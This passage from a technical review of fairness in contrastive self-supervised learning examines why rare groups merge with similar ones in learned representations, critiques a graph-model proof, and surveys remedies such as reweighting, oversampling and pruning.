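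Shen, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Does Representational Fairness Imply Empirical Fairness?*, also found little correlation between fairness in representations and fairness in predictions. They applied several methods for reducing bias to Bias in Bios and to a set of tweets. They then measured how well a second network could recover gender or, for the tweets, the author's dialect (a proxy for ethnicity) from the representations, and how much recognition rates differed between groups. The correlation was 0.072 for the tweets and −0.222 for the biographies. One method made gender perfectly recoverable by giving it directly to the classifier, yet scored 90.4 out of 100 for fair predictions. Another cut recoverability from 98% to 76.3% and scored 84.3, slightly below the untreated model's 85.1. The correlations rest on only a handful of methods, and recoverability is not the same as distance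 between groups, but the results still cast doubt on the assumption that a fairer-looking representation leads to fairer decisions.

Yfantidou, Spathis and colleagues (2024), in *Using Self-supervised Learning Can Improve Model Fairness*, are more optimistic about the method and the link. On health and sensor data, they compared a version of SimCLR with networks trained on labels and found up to 30% better fairness with a 2% loss in performance. They also measured how similar the two kinds of network's internal representations were for each demographic group, and this similarity differed more between groups where the gaps in performance were larger. These results do not contradict Maity and colleagues' findings, but they concern time series, and Yfantidou and colleagues did not measure whether groups had moved closer together in the representations.

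The newer evidence on language models is mixed. *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025) reviews earlier studies, some of which found little connection between bias inside a model and bias in its output after fine-tuning. Others found a stronger connection when people steered the model with prompts or had it write summaries. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) tests a hiring task by changing a model's internal activity directly. The researchers averaged that activity over résumés relevant to a job and subtracted the average over irrelevant ones. Adding the resulting vector to the model's activity reliably changed how often it recommended hiring. These internal signals differed between demographic groups even where the hiring decisions did not directly show a difference, which resembles the case of the female attorneys.

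Whether such a difference matters may depend on the labels. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) reports that gender could be predicted almost perfectly from vectors encoding applicants' résumés, essays, letters and transcripts. It warns that a model built on such vectors will readily learn any gender bias in the decisions it trains on. In Bias in Bios, the label is the occupation stated in the biography, so a classifier gains little by treating a female attorney as a paralegal. If the labels were an employer's past hiring decisions, they could reward that mistake, and the same encoder would then make it easier to learn.

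## The graph model: why rare groups merge with similar ones, and what might prevent it

Neither experiment shows why groups merge. Maity and colleagues' mathematical model includes only the loss, the group sizes and a record of which items are similar. It leaves out the images, the text and the encoder's architecture. If rare groups still merge with similar ones in this model, the loss alone is enough to cause it.

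### Items as nodes in a graph

Each item is a node in a graph, and a link between two nodes marks them as similar. For images, a link joins two altered copies of the same photograph or of similar photographs. A stochastic block model, a standard random model of networks, generates the graph from two sets of numbers. The share πₖ is the probability that a node belongs to group k, and the link probability αₖⱼ is the probability that a node in group k is linked to a node in group j. A rare group has a small share, and two similar groups have a high link probability.

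The encoder may place each node anywhere on a sphere, which assumes that the network is flexible enough to produce any arrangement of points. Fang, He and colleagues introduced this simplification in *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model* (2021) to study classifiers. The loss has the same form as SimCLR's, with links in place of positive pairs, so it pulls linked nodes together and pushes all nodes apart.

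Theorem 3.2 describes the best arrangement as the number of nodes goes to infinity. All nodes in group k then have the same vector hₖ, which is neural collapse, and these vectors minimise

−Σₖ πₖ Σⱼ wₖⱼ (hₖ·hⱼ)/τ + Σₖ πₖ log Σⱼ πⱼ exp(hₖ·hⱼ/τ)

where wₖⱼ = πⱼαₖⱼ / Σₗ πₗαₖₗ

This is the paper's equation 3.3. The product hₖ·hⱼ is the cosine between groups k and j, τ is the temperature, and wₖⱼ is the fraction of group k's links that lead to group j. The first part of the objective rewards closeness between linked groups, and the second penalises closeness to any group, in proportion to that group's share.

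The fractions wₖⱼ show why rarity matters. Suppose there are three groups. The link probability is 0.5 within each group and 0.4 between groups 1 and 2, and group 3 has no links to the others. If all three are equally large, 44% of group 1's links lead to group 2. If group 1's share falls to 1% and the other two split the rest, 98% of group 1's links lead to group 2, while fewer than 2% of group 2's links lead back. Group 1 is then attracted almost entirely to group 2, which is only weakly attracted to group 1.

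### The proof and its gaps

The proof begins by replacing the random links with their probabilities, so that the attraction depends only on the average vector of each group. Maity and colleagues then use Jensen's inequality, by which the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, to show that the repulsion is never lower than it would be if every node sat at its group's average. It equals that minimum only when all the nodes in each group coincide. For given averages, scattering a group's nodes therefore adds repulsion without adding attraction.

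The lemma behind the first step, Lemma C.2, is false as stated. Under the lemma, the differences between a single node's actual links and their probabilities average out, whatever vectors the other nodes have. Suppose the link probability is 0.5, the vectors of the linked nodes all point in one direction, and those of the unlinked nodes all point in the opposite direction. The error is then 0.5 however large the graph becomes.

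This can be repaired, because the theorem needs only the average error over all nodes, and no single choice of vectors can match every node's links. The average error is at most the norm of the matrix of differences between links and probabilities (the most that matrix can stretch a vector), divided by the number of nodes n. The norm grows roughly as √n, so the error shrinks roughly as 1/√n.

The last step also has a gap, because the proof compares only group averages that lie on the sphere, and the average of a scattered group lies inside it. The proof therefore does not rule out a scattered arrangement that does better, and the theorem may need an extra condition, such as enough links within each group.

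### The three-group simulation

Maity and colleagues also tested the model numerically. They generated graphs with three groups, where only groups 1 and 2 were linked to each other, and found the vectors by 30,000 steps of gradient descent. They shrank group 1 from 64 nodes to 16 and to 4. RH is again the distance relative to the balanced case.

| Nodes in group 1 | Cosine, groups 1 and 2 | Cosine, groups 2 and 3 | RH in the paper | RH implied by the cosines |
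|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.52 | −0.87 | – | – |
| 16 | 0.70 | −0.99 | 0.48 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 0.83 | −1.00 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

The angle between groups 1 and 2 falls from about 59 degrees to 46 and then 34, while the two large groups move to opposite sides of the sphere. The paper's RH of 0.48 does not match its cosines, which give (1 − 0.70)/(1 − 0.52) = 0.63. The balanced distance is 0.48, so the paper may have reported that by mistake. Either value means the groups move closer. The nodes within each group also end up with nearly identical vectors, as the theorem predicts, even though these graphs are small.

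### How similar two groups must be to merge fully

Equation 3.3 also makes it possible to work out how many links full merging requires. The following calculation is not in the paper. Take two equally large groups, 2 and 3, with no links between them. Only their mutual repulsion depends on where they lie, so they settle at opposite points. Now add a tiny group 1 that has links to group 2 but not to group 3. If its cosine with group 2 is x, its cosine with group 3 is −x. Let r be the link probability between groups 1 and 2 divided by the link probability within group 2. As group 1's share goes to zero, the best x minimises

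−(1 + r)x/τ + log cosh(x/τ) + cosh(x/τ)/cosh(1/τ)

where cosh(z) is the average of eᶻ and e⁻ᶻ. The first term is the attraction between groups 1 and 2. The second is group 1's repulsion from the large groups, and the third is their repulsion from group 1.

Full merging means x = 1, and it is optimal only if the expression is still falling when x reaches 1. This requires

r ≥ 2 tanh(1/τ) − 1

which is about 0.52 at a temperature of 1 and 0.93 at 0.5. At the lower temperature, which worked best in the original SimCLR tests on CIFAR-10, links between the groups would have to be nearly as common as links within them. The model therefore gives little reason to expect full merging in practice, and in the image experiment the rare classes did move only part of the way.

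Maity and colleagues computed the solutions for link probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1 between groups 1 and 2. At 0.4 the groups became identical once group 1's share fell below 1/64, and at 0.1 they did not merge. If the link probability within groups is 0.5 and the temperature is 1, r is 0.8 in the first case and 0.2 in the second, so the calculation also gives a merger only in the first. But for a link probability of 0.1 it gives a cosine near 0.77, whereas they report one below zero. Other settings would not remove this discrepancy, because the expression always slopes downwards at x = 0, so any links at all give a positive cosine in this limit.

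### Rival explanations

In the model, groups merge because of the links between them. But SimCLR never treats a car and a truck as a positive pair, because each positive pair is two copies of one photograph. The links between cars and trucks stand for a looser similarity, and the theory doesn't explain how that similarity affects training.

In *Optimal Representations for Generalized Contrastive Learning with Imbalanced Datasets*, Nguyen, Aeron and colleagues (2026) analyse the case without such links, where both items in a positive pair always belong to the same class. They prove that if one class is large enough and the others are equally small, the small classes all merge at the point opposite the large one. For the InfoNCE loss, this is guaranteed when the large class makes up a 0.9292 share of the data, but it can also happen below that share. When they trained a network on 2,700 CIFAR-10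 images of one class and 150 of each of two others, a share of 0.9, the two rare classes ended up at practically the same point.

Under Equation 3.3, rare groups can merge even when all links between groups are zero, so they don't need to be similar. Each rare group is repelled mostly by the dominant one, and the repulsion between rare groups is too weak to keep them apart.

This cannot explain why rare cars moved towards trucks. Nguyen and colleagues also prove that two classes of equal size must be equally far from any third class. In Maity and colleagues' image experiment, the nine common classes were the same size, so rare cars should have been as close to deer as to trucks. Instead, they moved much closer to trucks and hardly changed their distance from deer. The resemblance between cars and trucks must therefore affect where the encoder places them. It could do so through links, as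 in the graph model, or through the network itself, which may not easily give similar pictures very different vectors.

The SimSiam results favour the network as the explanation. SimSiam's loss has no negatives, so the theorem doesn't cover it, yet training with it also moved rare cars and trucks closer together.

Xue, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?*, show how training can discard information that an encoder could keep while still minimizing the loss. They first studied supervised contrastive learning, in which labels define the positive pairs. In a linear model, some solutions with the lowest possible loss distinguish the subclasses within a class, but the simplest solution (with the smallest weights) does not. They then trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 with labels for 20 broad classes. Its representations became better at separating the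 100 finer classes for about 200 epochs, then worse. Xue and colleagues conjecture that gradient descent's bias toward simple solutions causes this decline.

For contrastive learning without labels, they prove that when the representation has too few dimensions, the simplest solution keeps only the features that vary most across the data. They assume balanced data, but the result suggests one way rarity could do harm. A feature that matters for only 50 cars among 45,050 images varies very little across the whole set, so it could be among the first to be dropped.

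Liao and colleagues include rarity explicitly in their analysis of training. In their model, each input combines several features, some of them rare. Neurons first grow towards each feature at a rate that depends on how common it is. Some then specialise in a single feature, while others learn mixtures. By the end, rare features have smaller weights, and the number of neurons guaranteed to specialise in any one feature falls steeply as the imbalance grows. Neurons that learn mixtures could make a rare group harder to distinguish, but the model treats features as independent, so it contains no similar majority for the rare group to move towards.

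Fang and colleagues' theorem on contrastive learning assumes classes of equal size, which then spread out as evenly as possible. Their result on rare classes, which they call minority collapse, concerns ordinary classifiers trained with labels. It shows that the classifier's vectors for the rare classes become identical as the imbalance goes to infinity, and in their experiments this already happened at finite ratios. Maity and colleagues correctly describe the contrastive result as limited to balanced data. Nguyen and colleagues mistakenly credit the same paper with proving that rare classes merge in contrastive learning.

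### Changing the shares or the links

Since shares and link probabilities determine where the groups lie, Maity and colleagues suggest changing one or both. A developer could change the shares by reweighting the loss in favour of the rare group, and could change the links through what Maity and colleagues call "surgery" on the connections between groups. They cite Ma, Tsai and colleagues (2021), *Conditional Contrastive Learning for Improving Fairness in Self-Supervised Learning*, as an approach similar to this surgery.

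The effect of reweighting depends on which loss terms the developer reweights. If the weight w multiplies only the loss terms of the rare group's own items, the threshold for full merging in the calculation above becomes tanh(1/τ) − w(1 − tanh(1/τ)). At a temperature of 1, doubling the weight lowers the threshold from 0.52 to 0.28, which makes merging easier. Nearly all of a very rare group's links are to group 2, so merging minimises its own loss. The loss of the large groups, which use the rare items as negatives, mainly keeps the two apart. The rare items must therefore also count for more as negatives and as partners in links. Drawing them more often during training does all of this.

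Oversampling has its own limits, since repeating images adds no new information about a class. Fang and colleagues trained a classifier on FashionMNIST, a collection of clothing images, with 6,000 images in each of five common classes and six in each of five rare ones. Oversampling raised accuracy on the rare classes from 20.3% to 57.2%. But the rate that fully evened out the classes did not give the best test accuracy in any of their six set-ups.

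Changing the links is difficult for a different reason. In the same calculation at a temperature of 1, making links between groups 1 and 2 very scarce lowers their cosine only to about 0.63, while removing them all lowers it to zero. This happens because the loss averages over each item's links, and a tiny group has so few internal links that even scarce outside ones dominate. The change would have to leave the rare group with far fewer links to group 2 than within itself.

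### Doing without group labels

Both remedies require group labels, which most contrastive training lacks. Maity and colleagues suggest finding a substitute for the labels and point to several methods from supervised learning. One is GRASP, introduced in *Outlier-Robust Group Inference via Gradient Space Clustering* (Zeng, Greenewald and colleagues, 2022), which Yurochkin co-wrote. GRASP infers groups by clustering examples according to their gradients, which describe how training on each example would change the model. In logistic regression, the gradient is the example's features multiplied by the classifier's error. Examples that the model gets wrong in the same way end up together, which can reveal a minority that is hard to find from the features alone. Computing these errors requires task labels, though. A contrastive version would have to use the gradient of the contrastive loss, which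 depends on the other items in the batch.

Other supervised methods ignore groups and give more weight to examples with a high loss. Applying such weights only to each item's own contrastive loss could encourage merging, for the reason given above. Boosted contrastive learning, which Maity and colleagues tested on images, instead alters high-loss images more heavily. In the graph model, this is closer to changing links than to changing shares.

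Xue and colleagues' analysis suggests that larger representations and alterations that disrupt irrelevant features might help, and neither change needs group labels. They added an irrelevant signal to CIFAR-10 images and widened the network, which enlarged its representations. As the width setting increased from 4 to 128, accuracy rose from 86.7% to 97.7% on broad classes and from 34.4% to 76.7% on finer ones. They did not test this on rare groups.

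Liao and colleagues analyse pruning, which temporarily switches off the neurons with the smallest weights at each step. In their theory, these neurons carry the rare features. Switching them off raises the loss on items with rare features, so those items have more influence on the next update, which applies to all neurons, including those switched off. On a version of CIFAR-10 whose largest class had 100 times as many images as its smallest, pruning raised accuracy from 74.2% to 81.3%. But the gap between the most common and the rarest fifth of the classes barely changed, from 5.69 to 5.62 points, so common classes gained about as much as rare ones. On CIFAR-100 with the same imbalance, the gap shrank from 7.11 to 4.38 points. These tests measure only accuracy, so it is unknown whether pruning also reduces merging.
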